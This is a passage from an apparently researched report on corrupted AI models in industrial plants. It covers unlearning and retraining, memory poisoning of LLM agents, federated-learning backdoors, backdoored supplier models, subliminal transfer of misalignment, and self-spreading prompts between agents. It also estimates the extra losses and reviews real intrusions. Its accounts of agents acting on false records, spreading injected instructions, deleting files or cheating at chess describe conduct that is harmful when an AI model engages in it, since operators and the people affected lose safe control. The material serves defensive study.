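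The method was less reliable against several backdoors at once. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the agent's internal activity after its behaviour returned to normal.

### Machine unlearning

If engineers know which training samples are poisoned, the simplest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. This is quick for a plant's detector, since the plain autoencoder that Ozbek and colleagues tested took about two minutes to train. Retraining a large model can take too much computation, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular samples.

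Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None of the methods removed the effects of every attack.

In one test, 750 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 89.2% when it was retrained without them. The best unlearning method continued training on the remaining clean images and reached 87.7%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. Retraining only the last layers left accuracy at 49.9%, and other methods left the classifier guessing at random. Even the best method typically failed against attacks that made the model misjudge particular images. Overall accuracy stayed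 high in those cases, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the failure.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simplified linear models. The first is that poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary samples do, so undoing the change takes more training. The second is that poisoned samples move the model in directions almost at right angles to those in which clean data move it. The product of the gradients in the formula above is then close to zero, so clean training does little to reverse the damage.

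An attacker can even prepare data so that unlearning strengthens a backdoor. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the poisoned data contain two groups of samples with the same trigger. One group teaches the model the attacker's response to the trigger, and the other counteracts it, so the backdoor is weak at first. When the operator has the model unlearn the counteracting group, the backdoor's success rate more than doubles in some cases. The attack depends on the operator choosing to unlearn that group. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on images with wrong labels and images with triggers, and found that the results varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

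### Poisoned data in the training archive

Retraining from scratch works only if the archive is clean. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the researchers manipulated 1% of the training data and then retrained without the manipulated samples they had identified. The harmful effects came back even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated samples. In a dataset of 50,000 samples, the unidentified fifth would be 100 samples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) likewise describes how any poison left in the archive puts the trigger into the new model.

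Unlearning can work better than retraining when only some of the poisoned samples have been identified, because some methods use those samples to find and weaken the parts of the model that respond to the poison. One such method in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the manipulated samples identified. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds spare capacity to the network, steers the corruption into it and then switches that part off, which can remove the effects of samples nobody has found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports an advantage over earlier methods when only 10% of the poisoned samples were available.

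Some evidence also favours retraining. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts from an input that the model gets wrong and traces the error back to a suspect subset of the training data. Retraining without that subset was effective against three attacks on image models. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the poison engineers can find. A plant has an advantage over an image collection because its records have timestamps. If engineers know when an intrusion began and ended, they can discard all the data from that period without judging each reading.

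Poisoned data may eventually leave the training set even if nobody notices the intrusion. Suppose a plant retrains its detector from scratch every week on the last eight weeks of readings, and an intruder falsifies two full weeks. When the intrusion ends, the poisoned share is 2/8, or 25%. It stays there for six more weeks, because the weeks leaving the training set are all from before the intrusion. It then falls to 12.5% in the seventh week and to zero in the eighth.

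This recovery requires the plant to discard old data and train each new model from scratch. If the plant keeps everything, two poisoned weeks still make up 3.8% of a full year's archive and never disappear. The software that Kravchik and colleagues tested continued training from the current network, so a clean archive would not by itself guarantee a clean model. Further training would have to undo what the network had learned from the old readings.

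### When the detector rejects genuine readings

The schedule also fails if the detector selects its own training data. Suppose the two poisoned weeks have changed the detector so much that genuine readings now raise an alarm. The detector then leaves those readings out of the archive, so no new data enters it after the intruder has gone. The old clean weeks still expire on time, so the poisoned share of the archive rises.

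| Weeks after the intrusion ends | Poisoned share if the detector accepts genuine readings | Poisoned share if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 100% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | No data left |

If the software instead keeps the last eight weeks' worth of accepted readings, however old they are, the archive stops changing and the corruption stays indefinitely.

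The time an intruder needs to bring this about depends on the detector. For example, the simple detector that accepts any reading within 10 of its mean could calculate that mean from the last eight weeks. The true readings are always 50, and the intruder sends false ones 9.9 above the current mean. After two weeks the mean has risen only to 52.6, so the detector would still accept true readings and would recover on schedule if the intruder left then. After six weeks the mean is 60.2, and the detector rejects true readings. If the intruder leaves at that point, the mean keeps rising, to 61.6 a week later and 63.6 the week after, because the last two clean weeks drop out of the average.

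Every true reading would set off an alarm, giving operators a clear warning, though they might mistake it for a broken sensor or drift. An engineer can end the lockout by overriding the detector's selection and retraining on a period known to be clean, or by restoring an earlier version. An intruder who wants to avoid attention has to keep the detector accepting genuine readings, as Kravchik and colleagues' attack did. In a detector this simple, those readings then help remove the poison's effect once the intruder has gone, so the least noticeable corruption is also the easiest to recover from.

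### False records in an agent's memory

An agent's memory has no expiry date unless its designers add one. Suppose a maintenance assistant reads a supplier's bulletin that an intruder has altered, and saves a note that the site has approved longer intervals between pump inspections. Months later, an engineer asks for a new maintenance schedule. The software retrieves the note because it is relevant to the request, and the assistant plans fewer inspections. The bulletin may no longer exist by then, and the engineer sees only the schedule.

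Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages of such an attack separately. If $p_s$ is the chance that the agent saves the false record, $p_r$ the chance that the software later retrieves it, and $p_u$ the chance that the agent then acts on it, the overall chance is

$$P = p_s\, p_r\, p_u$$

The later two stages depend on the ones before them, so blocking any one stage stops the attack. The attacker could alter a document that the agent read but could not access the memory or later sessions. The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false record. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false records and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions. Once software had retrieved a false record, agents acted as the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.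 When a separate program managed the memory, the complete attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour, and in up to 66% of tests where an agent's later task was related to the false record.

According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the 2024 attack AgentPoison succeeded in 62.6% of trials with less than 0.1% of the memory entries poisoned, but the attacker had to write to the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an ordinary user's questions lead the agent to write false reasoning into its own records. Averaged over several agents and tasks, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agent later followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of cases. The attack assumes that all users share one memory, which is plausible for an assistant that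 serves a whole control room.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated this attack on a medical-records agent and found that its success depended heavily on what was already in the memory. With an empty memory, the agent used the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials with one language model and 53% with another. With six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. The software retrieved at most three records per question, so genuine records could displace false ones. With the second model, the false records still got through almost every time, but the agent followed the correct examples instead. The experiment covered only one pair of patients, but it suggests that a false record about a rarely discussed valve would be more dangerous than one about a pump with a long history.

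Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *MemoryDojo*, testing five memory systems on 155 task sequences. They inserted one poisoned message into each sequence, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Attack success rose by about 2% to 31% when a language model first tailored the message to the memory system.

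Time alone seems to offer little protection. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that several attacks still had high success rates after the agent completed five harmless tasks, and that success rates did not generally decline steadily. Those tasks were questions about unrelated sources, so they may not have added anything that competed with the false record. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), false records influenced later sessions under every type of attack tested on two agents. The agent that automatically loaded its memory at the start of each session was much more vulnerable than the one that had to search for it.

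Deleting a false record fully solves the problem if it is the only copy, because the model's weights have not changed. Finding every version is difficult because memory software may have summarised the record, merged it with a genuine one or linked it to other notes. A search for the original wording can miss these versions.

### Actions that produce the next training data

An agent that acts on a false record may create new ones. In the maintenance example, the assistant might save its own schedule, with the longer inspection intervals, as a record of completed work. If someone then deleted the note about the bulletin, the schedule would remain, and the assistant could use it as a precedent. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and track it separately from whether the original record survives. Their software did not save retrieved memories a second time, so false records could spread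 only through what the agent wrote and did or through later rewriting of the memory.

Controllers and maintenance models can get into similar loops. If a corrupted model rates a worn bearing as healthy and engineers postpone its inspection, nobody records a fault. The next training set contains another period in which the bearing appeared healthy. The loop lasts until the machine breaks down or someone inspects it for another reason.

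Whether such a loop corrects itself depends on which choice the false data favour. For example, a controller might run a pump at either of two speeds, always choosing the one with the lower average cost in its records. The slow speed costs 10 per hour. The fast speed costs 8, but an intruder has changed its 100 hourly records to 12. The controller therefore always chooses the slow speed and adds no new records of the fast one, so the false average of 12 is never corrected.

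Now suppose that the fast speed really costs 12 and the intruder has changed the 100 records to 6. The controller chooses the fast speed, and each hour of use adds a true record. After $n$ hours, the average recorded cost is

$$\frac{600 + 12n}{100 + n}$$

This exceeds 10 once $n$ is greater than 200, and the controller goes back to the slow speed. False data that make a bad option look good can therefore cause immediate damage, but they also lead the system to try that option and collect evidence against them. The effect can last much longer when false data make a good option look bad, because the system then avoids the experience that would correct them.

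Engineers can break the first loop by deleting the false records, if they can identify them, and measuring again at the fast speed. Otherwise the controller has to try that speed occasionally. It would need just over 100 trial hours to bring the false average below 10, which is more than three months at one hour a day. Such trials are reasonable for a pump's energy use. They are much harder to justify when the avoided setting might damage equipment, because the intruder changed the records that would show whether it is safe.

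## How corrupted behaviour passes from one system to another

A false record of a pump's running costs affects only the controller that uses it. But if plants share models, training data or AI agents, corrupted behaviour can reach sites that the intruder never entered. It can spread through joint training, a supplier's model, data generated by another model, or agents' shared messages and memory.

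### Joint training across sites

An oil company may run dozens of wellheads and pumping stations, each with too few recorded attacks to train a good detector alone. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the new model back to every site:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

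Here $w_t$ stands for the shared model's parameters in round $t$, $N$ is the number of sites, and $u_i$ is the change that site $i$ proposes.

Suppose ten plants share a model with a single parameter, which has settled at 0. Nine plants propose no change, and an intruder makes the tenth propose a change of 1. Averaging the proposals moves the shared parameter to 0.1. But the formula doesn't limit the size of a proposal. If the intruder sends 10 instead, the parameter moves to 1, and all ten plants receive the model the intruder wanted.

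*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls this model replacement. It works best when the model has almost finished learning, because the changes from honest participants are then small. Enlarging the false change by less than the full factor can still plant a working backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than a series of false updates over many rounds, although a backdoor from a single participant may fade as the others continue training.

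The server can restore the one-tenth limit by capping each contribution. With a cap of 1, a proposal of 10 counts as 1, and the shared parameter again moves by 0.1. In general, $f$ corrupted sites can move the average in one round by at most

$$\frac{fB}{n}$$

where $B$ is the cap and $n$ is the number of contributions the server accepts. If the server wrongly rejects four of the nine honest plants, $n$ falls to 6 and the intruder's share rises from a tenth to a sixth.

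This limit applies to each round, so the total shift depends on whether honest data counteract it. If the nine honest plants' data favour a value of 0, the shift levels off at about 0.11, where their proposals to undo it balance the intruder's push of 1, as in Kloft and Laskov's formula for the running average. If their data never contain a backdoor's trigger, nothing counteracts the shift, and ten rounds of 0.1 add up to the full change.

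### Tests on industrial network traffic

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, tested several averaging rules on a public collection of industrial network traffic. They divided the data among ten simulated oilfield sites and trained a detector to recognise normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 15 classes, which gives rare attacks the same weight as common ones. Joint training scored 0.706, compared with 0.536 for a site training alone and 0.716 for a model trained on all the data in one place. Most of the gain over training alone came from attacks that a site had rarely recorded.

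They compared plain averaging with these alternatives:

- A size limit rejects any contribution more than 3.5 times as large as a reference update, which the server computes from 1,500 clean records.
- A direction check also rejects contributions that point too far away from the reference update.
- Clipping shrinks each accepted contribution to at most the size of the reference update.
- A trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest proposals for each parameter and averages the other four.
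- Multi-Krum keeps the contributions that are closest to their neighbours.

| Averaging rule | Macro-F1 without attack | Macro-F1 with 2 sites sending reversed changes | Macro-F1 with 3 adaptive attackers | Backdoor success with 2 corrupted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Size limit | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.039 | 100% |
| Size limit and direction check | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.571 | 100% |
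| Size limit, direction check and clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |

The reversed changes were the honest ones multiplied by −4. If all sites would otherwise propose the same change, eight honest contributions of 1 and two reversed contributions of −4 add up to zero, so the shared model learns nothing. The size limit stopped this attack because the reversed changes exceeded it.

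The adaptive attackers knew the limit and stayed 5% below it. In early clean rounds, a typical honest contribution was 1.22 times the size of the reference. Three attackers, each at about 3.3 times the reference size, therefore outweighed seven honest sites, with a combined size of about 10 times the reference compared with 8.5. A limit gives useful protection only if it is close to the size of honest contributions, which explains why clipping helped.

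A tighter limit excludes more honest sites, though. With a limit of 1.5 instead of 3.5, the server rejected 43.5% of honest contributions. It accepted 82.4% of those from the third of sites with the most typical traffic, but only 33.7% from the least typical third. Multi-Krum had the same bias, with acceptance rates of 93.5% and 40.7%. The sites it left out were those with rare kinds of attack, whose data the other sites most needed. Clipping reduces a contribution without discarding it, and it lowered macro-F1 by only 0.011.

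The direction check also depends on an independent reference. When Aljumaily and colleagues used the previous round's average as the reference, two adaptive attackers gradually shifted it in their favour. The server then rejected 85% of honest contributions, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012. The retrained detectors described earlier failed for a similar reason, because they also used their own past output to select trusted data.

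Backdoors passed the size and direction checks because the contributions that planted them were small and pointed in much the same direction as honest ones. The trimmed mean stopped most of them, perhaps because few sites proposed the unusual changes. Multi-Krum blocked the backdoor almost completely in five runs and did not block it at all in the other five.

No rule was best against every attack, and the adaptive attack was designed against the size limit and direction check, so the comparison favours the other two rules. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) reports up to 99.01% accuracy for its own federated detector, in experiments that included runs with up to half the participants hostile. Because it used different traffic and a different measure, this result does not show that *SecureDyn-FL* solves the problem Aljumaily and colleagues found. Both studies used public datasets, and neither shows how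 such attacks would work among real plants.

### A shared supplier model or update

A supplier can train a model once and install copies at hundreds of plants. Every copy has the same parameters, so if an intruder corrupts the original, every customer installs the corrupted model through their normal process. Customers cannot detect this by checking their own records, which remain clean. A checksum, which confirms that a file has not changed since its publication, does not help if the supplier published a corrupted model.

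Customers may also build their own systems on the supplied model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers a provider that releases a backdoored base model, which customers fine-tune on clean data. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies a supplied world model, which predicts how a machine or environment will respond to an action. Customers train or run a controller inside that model instead of on real equipment. The attacker cannot access the controller, its goals or the customer's data, but the controller still acts on the world model's false predictions.

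AI agents can also share a public registry from which they install skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry can reach every agent that automatically installs skills from the registry. It compares attacks on agent software to the SolarWinds case, in which intruders hid code in a software update that customers then installed.

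The best-documented cases involving AI models come from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models there and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%). Many such attacks exploit pickle, a file format that can run program code when someone loads the model. In March 2026, researchers found a file disguised as a version of the language model Qwen2. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that the file contained only code that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

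These cases show that attackers use model-sharing sites and that users download their files, but not that anyone has spread harmful learned behaviour this way. The malicious code, which news reports often call a "backdoor", is ordinary malware that would work just as well in a file unrelated to AI. Download counts also do not show how many computers ran the code.

The usual remedy is the SafeTensors file format. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that it prevents this kind of code execution but does not address how the model itself behaves. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) adds that file scanners do not inspect what a model does while running. The tools that found the malicious files would therefore have missed learned backdoors, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist.

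### Training one model on another's outputs

Developers often use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. The student can copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. If a corrupted detector labels false tank-level readings as normal, and engineers use those labels to train a compact version for a PLC, the compact version learns the same error. Engineers could find the error by checking the labels against reliable measurements.

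Subliminal learning, the effect behind the German-answering model described earlier, is harder to catch because the training data seem unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the final study, in which researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite, named it 12% of the time, so the preference came from the teacher rather than from training on numbers in general.

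Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. A student model trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The same happened when the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning. Control students of aligned teachers did not show this effect, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*.

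The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta$, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by $\Delta$. For a small change, the teacher's outputs on number tasks then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to each parameter. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes its parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To find out whether this step leads towards the teacher, take its dot product with $\Delta$:

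$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the numbers at all. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, and training on the same numbers may move it in an unrelated direction.

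Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. One student model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training, but 12.9% with no instructions (8.9% before training).

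Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model. The teacher and student did not need to share a starting point, training data, size or design, but transfer between different models was usually much weaker. Among small models of one family, 97% of students that were copies of their teacher showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

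The form of the training data also affects how a preference passes between models. In the tests above, students learned from the numbers the teacher had written. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, a common technique in distillation. With this training, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

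Backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students on 90,000 of its number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A student trained only on the written numbers needed millions of sequences and reached 17.0% at best. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. But improved skill at counting letters did not pass to a student built on a different base model.

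Ordinary text may pass on corrupted behaviour better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed favourable attitudes between different families of models through short, harmless-looking answers. None of the 11 data-screening methods they tried eliminated the effect.

For a plant, the clearest risk is a maintenance assistant trained on text written by a corrupted version of the same model. The student model usually acquires a weaker form of the trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the misalignment passed on this way as diffuse and modest, so subliminal learning is a poor way to cause a specific fault such as an overflowing tank. Nearly all the research concerns language models, and the studies described here did not test sensor data.

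### Messages and shared memory between AI agents

Agents can pass on corrupted behaviour without any training, because one agent's output is often another's input. The best-known early experiment is Morris II (2024), named after a computer worm of 1988. Its researchers wrote an email that told an AI email assistant to carry out a harmful task and to repeat the instructions in its own messages. An assistant that automatically stored incoming mail and consulted it when drafting replies could pass the text to the next assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the test used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The test was controlled, and the text did not spread through public email.

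Whether such a text continues to spread depends on how many agents each carrier meets and how often it succeeds. If a carrier meets $m$ new agents and passes the text to each with probability $p$, it produces $mp$ new carriers on average. After $g$ generations, one carrier has led to about

$$(mp)^g$$

carriers in the latest generation. The number grows if $m$ is greater than $1/p$ and shrinks if it is smaller. Growth also slows once few unaffected agents remain.

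*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured $p$ in a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent lost its conversation history between meetings and kept only its files. The researchers used an automated search to find texts that spread well and made agents carry out an action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting files. Of the agents that took up a text, 88% saved it in the file that held their standing instructions, and these agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they did not mention it to the next agent. Overall, $p$ was about 0.5. At that rate, the number of carriers doubles with each generation if each carrier meets four new agents, and halves if each meets only one.

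Several things lowered $p$:

- The model mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Agents with work to do often became occupied with it and did not pass the text on.
- A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Some of these agents even persuaded carriers to delete the text.
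- Paraphrasing wore the message down. In tests with ideological texts, some continued to spread after losing most of their original content. The texts that survived best told agents to copy them word for word.

On a simulated social network, unrelated posts diluted the message and agents trusted it less. Only a hybrid text that relied partly on ordinary malicious code spread well there. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence that any was very successful.

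Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a more successful attack in *AgentWorm*. They tested it on an isolated network against OpenClaw, a widely used agent program. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models, and it spread through up to five agents in succession before changes in the wording weakened it. Attacks through shared skills succeeded in 82% of trials, so the supplier route and the agent route can reinforce each other. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had it switched on.

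A plant probably has too few agents for corrupted behaviour to spread exponentially, and most of them have specific tasks. But an intruder may need it to spread only once, from an agent that reads suppliers' emails to one that writes work orders. If the agents share a memory, they do not have to exchange messages, because they can all read the same false entry.

### Learned spread, computer worms and physical cascades

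An ordinary computer worm copies itself from one machine to another, for example through a software flaw. The receiving machine does not have to learn anything or even contain AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a newer kind, in which a language model examines each machine, chooses an attack, gains control and starts another copy. This kind still spreads by breaking into computers, whereas self-replicating prompts spread through applications that are processing text as their designers intended.

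A disturbance can spread physically between pieces of equipment without passing through software. In the simulated chemical plant that Kravchik and colleagues attacked, a surge of liquid from one vessel flowed through a pipe into the next and pushed it over its safety limit. Any controller that opened the valve in the same way would have had the same effect.

| Kind of spread | What passes on | How it reaches the next system | What can remain afterwards |
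|---|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Model parameters, training data or text | Through training, installation or reading | Corrupted models, archives and memories |
| Computer worm | Program code | Through a software flaw, stolen password or similar access | Malicious code and altered files |
| Physical cascade | Material, pressure, heat or electricity | Through pipes, cables or other connections | Damaged equipment and abnormal readings |

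Removing a worm, or restarting connected units after a cascade, does not complete the repair if detectors at any of the sites have retrained on readings taken during the incident.

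## How much a corrupted model adds to the damage of an intrusion

An intrusion into a plant costs money even if no AI system learns anything from it. Damage amplification is the extra loss that comes from what AI systems learned during the intrusion. Estimating it means comparing the total loss with the loss the same intruder would have caused if the models had not been corrupted.

### Four parts of the loss

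A simple formula separates the parts of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = n\,(E + h\,t_h + s\,t_s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of affected sites and $E$ is the cost of damaged equipment at each. While the intrusion is hidden, a site loses $h$ per day for $t_h$ days, for example through wasted energy or spoiled product. It then loses $s$ per day during an outage of $t_s$ days. If the sites differ, their losses have to be calculated separately and added.

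| What the AI system learned | Part of the loss that rises | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A detector accepts an attack as normal | Hidden days, and sometimes equipment harm | An attack is under way and nothing else reveals it |
| A controller makes the process unstable | Equipment harm and outage | Engineers put it into service without testing it on true data |
| A forecast or maintenance model gives bad advice | Daily loss while hidden, later equipment harm | Operators follow the advice |
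| Corruption remains after the intruder has gone | Outage days, or a second incident | The plant needs the model in order to run, or trusts it again too soon |
| Several sites use the same corrupted model or agents | Number of sites | The model does harm at the other sites too |

A detector that has learned to ignore an overflow adds nothing to the loss until an intruder or a fault overfills the tank. A corrupted model prolongs an outage only if operators will not restart without it. Many plants could switch off an attack detector and run for a few weeks with more people watching the screens, but they would find it harder to run without a controller.

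### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an intruder costs one site 0.1 million a day for 5 undetected days and 1 million a day for a 10-day outage, with no equipment damage:

$$0.1 \times 5 + 1 \times 10 = 10.5 \text{ million}$$

Now suppose that corrupted models hide the intrusion for 30 days, extend the outage to 15 days and carry the problem to two more sites with the same losses:

$$3 \times (0.1 \times 30 + 1 \times 15) = 54 \text{ million}$$

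The loss is about five times as large. All these inputs are invented, so this factor is not an estimate for real plants, but the example helps show which inputs matter most.

| What changes | Total loss (millions) | Increase (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5 | – |
| 30 hidden days instead of 5 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| 15-day outage instead of 10 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| Both of these, at one site | 18.0 | 7.5 |
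| Three sites, with the original durations | 31.5 | 21.0 |
| Everything | 54.0 | 43.5 |

Most of the increase comes from the corruption spreading to two more sites. Keeping it to one site would avoid 36 million of the extra 43.5 million, or 83%. Spread alone adds 21 million, and the other 15 million arises because the two additional sites also have the longer hidden period and the longer outage.

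That makes the assumption about the other two sites the weakest point of the example. If their only corrupted model is a detector and nobody attacks them, they might only stop for two days each while engineers replace it. The total is then 18 + 4 = 22 million, about twice the original loss. Equipment damage also reduces the factor. If the intruder destroys 20 million worth of machinery at a single site with or without poisoning, the corrupted models raise the loss by only 25%, from 30.5 to 38 million.

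The loss is 54 million if the poisoning works. If an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, the expected extra loss is 4.35 million.

### Five intrusions that did not need poisoning

Real intrusions have raised every part of the loss without corrupting a model. The best-known case of equipment damage is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It took over Siemens controllers that set motor speeds. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) linked it to the roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges that Iran replaced in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the plant's peak number. They called their assessment preliminary, but a later report from the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated that Stuxnet had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges.

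One version of the attack sped the centrifuges up for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them down for 50 minutes and then waited again. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted operators. Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, according to officials whom Albright and colleagues cite. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would be about 870 a year, so ordinary breakdowns probably hid the attack well.

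In 2017, intruders used Triton, a program built to attack safety equipment, against the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), they accidentally shut down one safety controller on 2 June. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after seven days, which gave the intruders two more months inside the network. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the process down. This second stoppage lasted 10 days and cost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, but caused no physical damage. That is about $94,000 a day, surprisingly little for a whole refinery, so the estimate may leave out part of the loss.

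The largest published costs come from attacks on companies' ordinary computers. In March 2019, intruders encrypted computers across the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. Four of its five business areas used manual procedures to keep production close to normal, and the fifth had the worst losses. Hydro estimates the total cost at around 800 million Norwegian kroner.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its computer systems after an attack in late August 2025 and stopped production at its main British plants. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reports that factories stayed shut for over a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* reports that the attack affected them largely by disrupting JLR's manufacturing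 and supply chains. If the attack had also corrupted models that the factories could not run without, a longer stoppage while engineers checked them would therefore have cost other businesses money too.

JLR (2026) reported that production returned to normal by mid-November. Its full-year profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but this fall does not measure the attack's cost, because JLR also names US tariffs, difficulties in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models as causes and does not separate their effects.

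The attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 did little harm to energy supplies. CERT Polska, the national team that handled the case, describes damage to control and communication devices at 30 or more wind and solar farms in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Attackers also spent months infiltrating a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the program meant to erase the plant's data.

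A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the intruder got in through a wind farm and a private mobile network, explored the plant's systems for a week, and then stopped its controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators restored them quickly, and customers noticed nothing.

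| Intrusion | Equipment harm | Interruption | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, around 2009 | About 1,000 centrifuges | 11 of 18 centrifuge groups in one module disconnected | – |
| Triton, 2017 | None | 7 days, then 10 days | $938,000 in revenue for the second stoppage |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computers needed rebuilding | Severe in one business area | About 800 million kroner |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Computer systems shut down | Over a month | £1.9 billion for the British economy |
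| Poland, December 2025 | Control and communication devices at more than 30 sites | A short outage at one heat plant | – |

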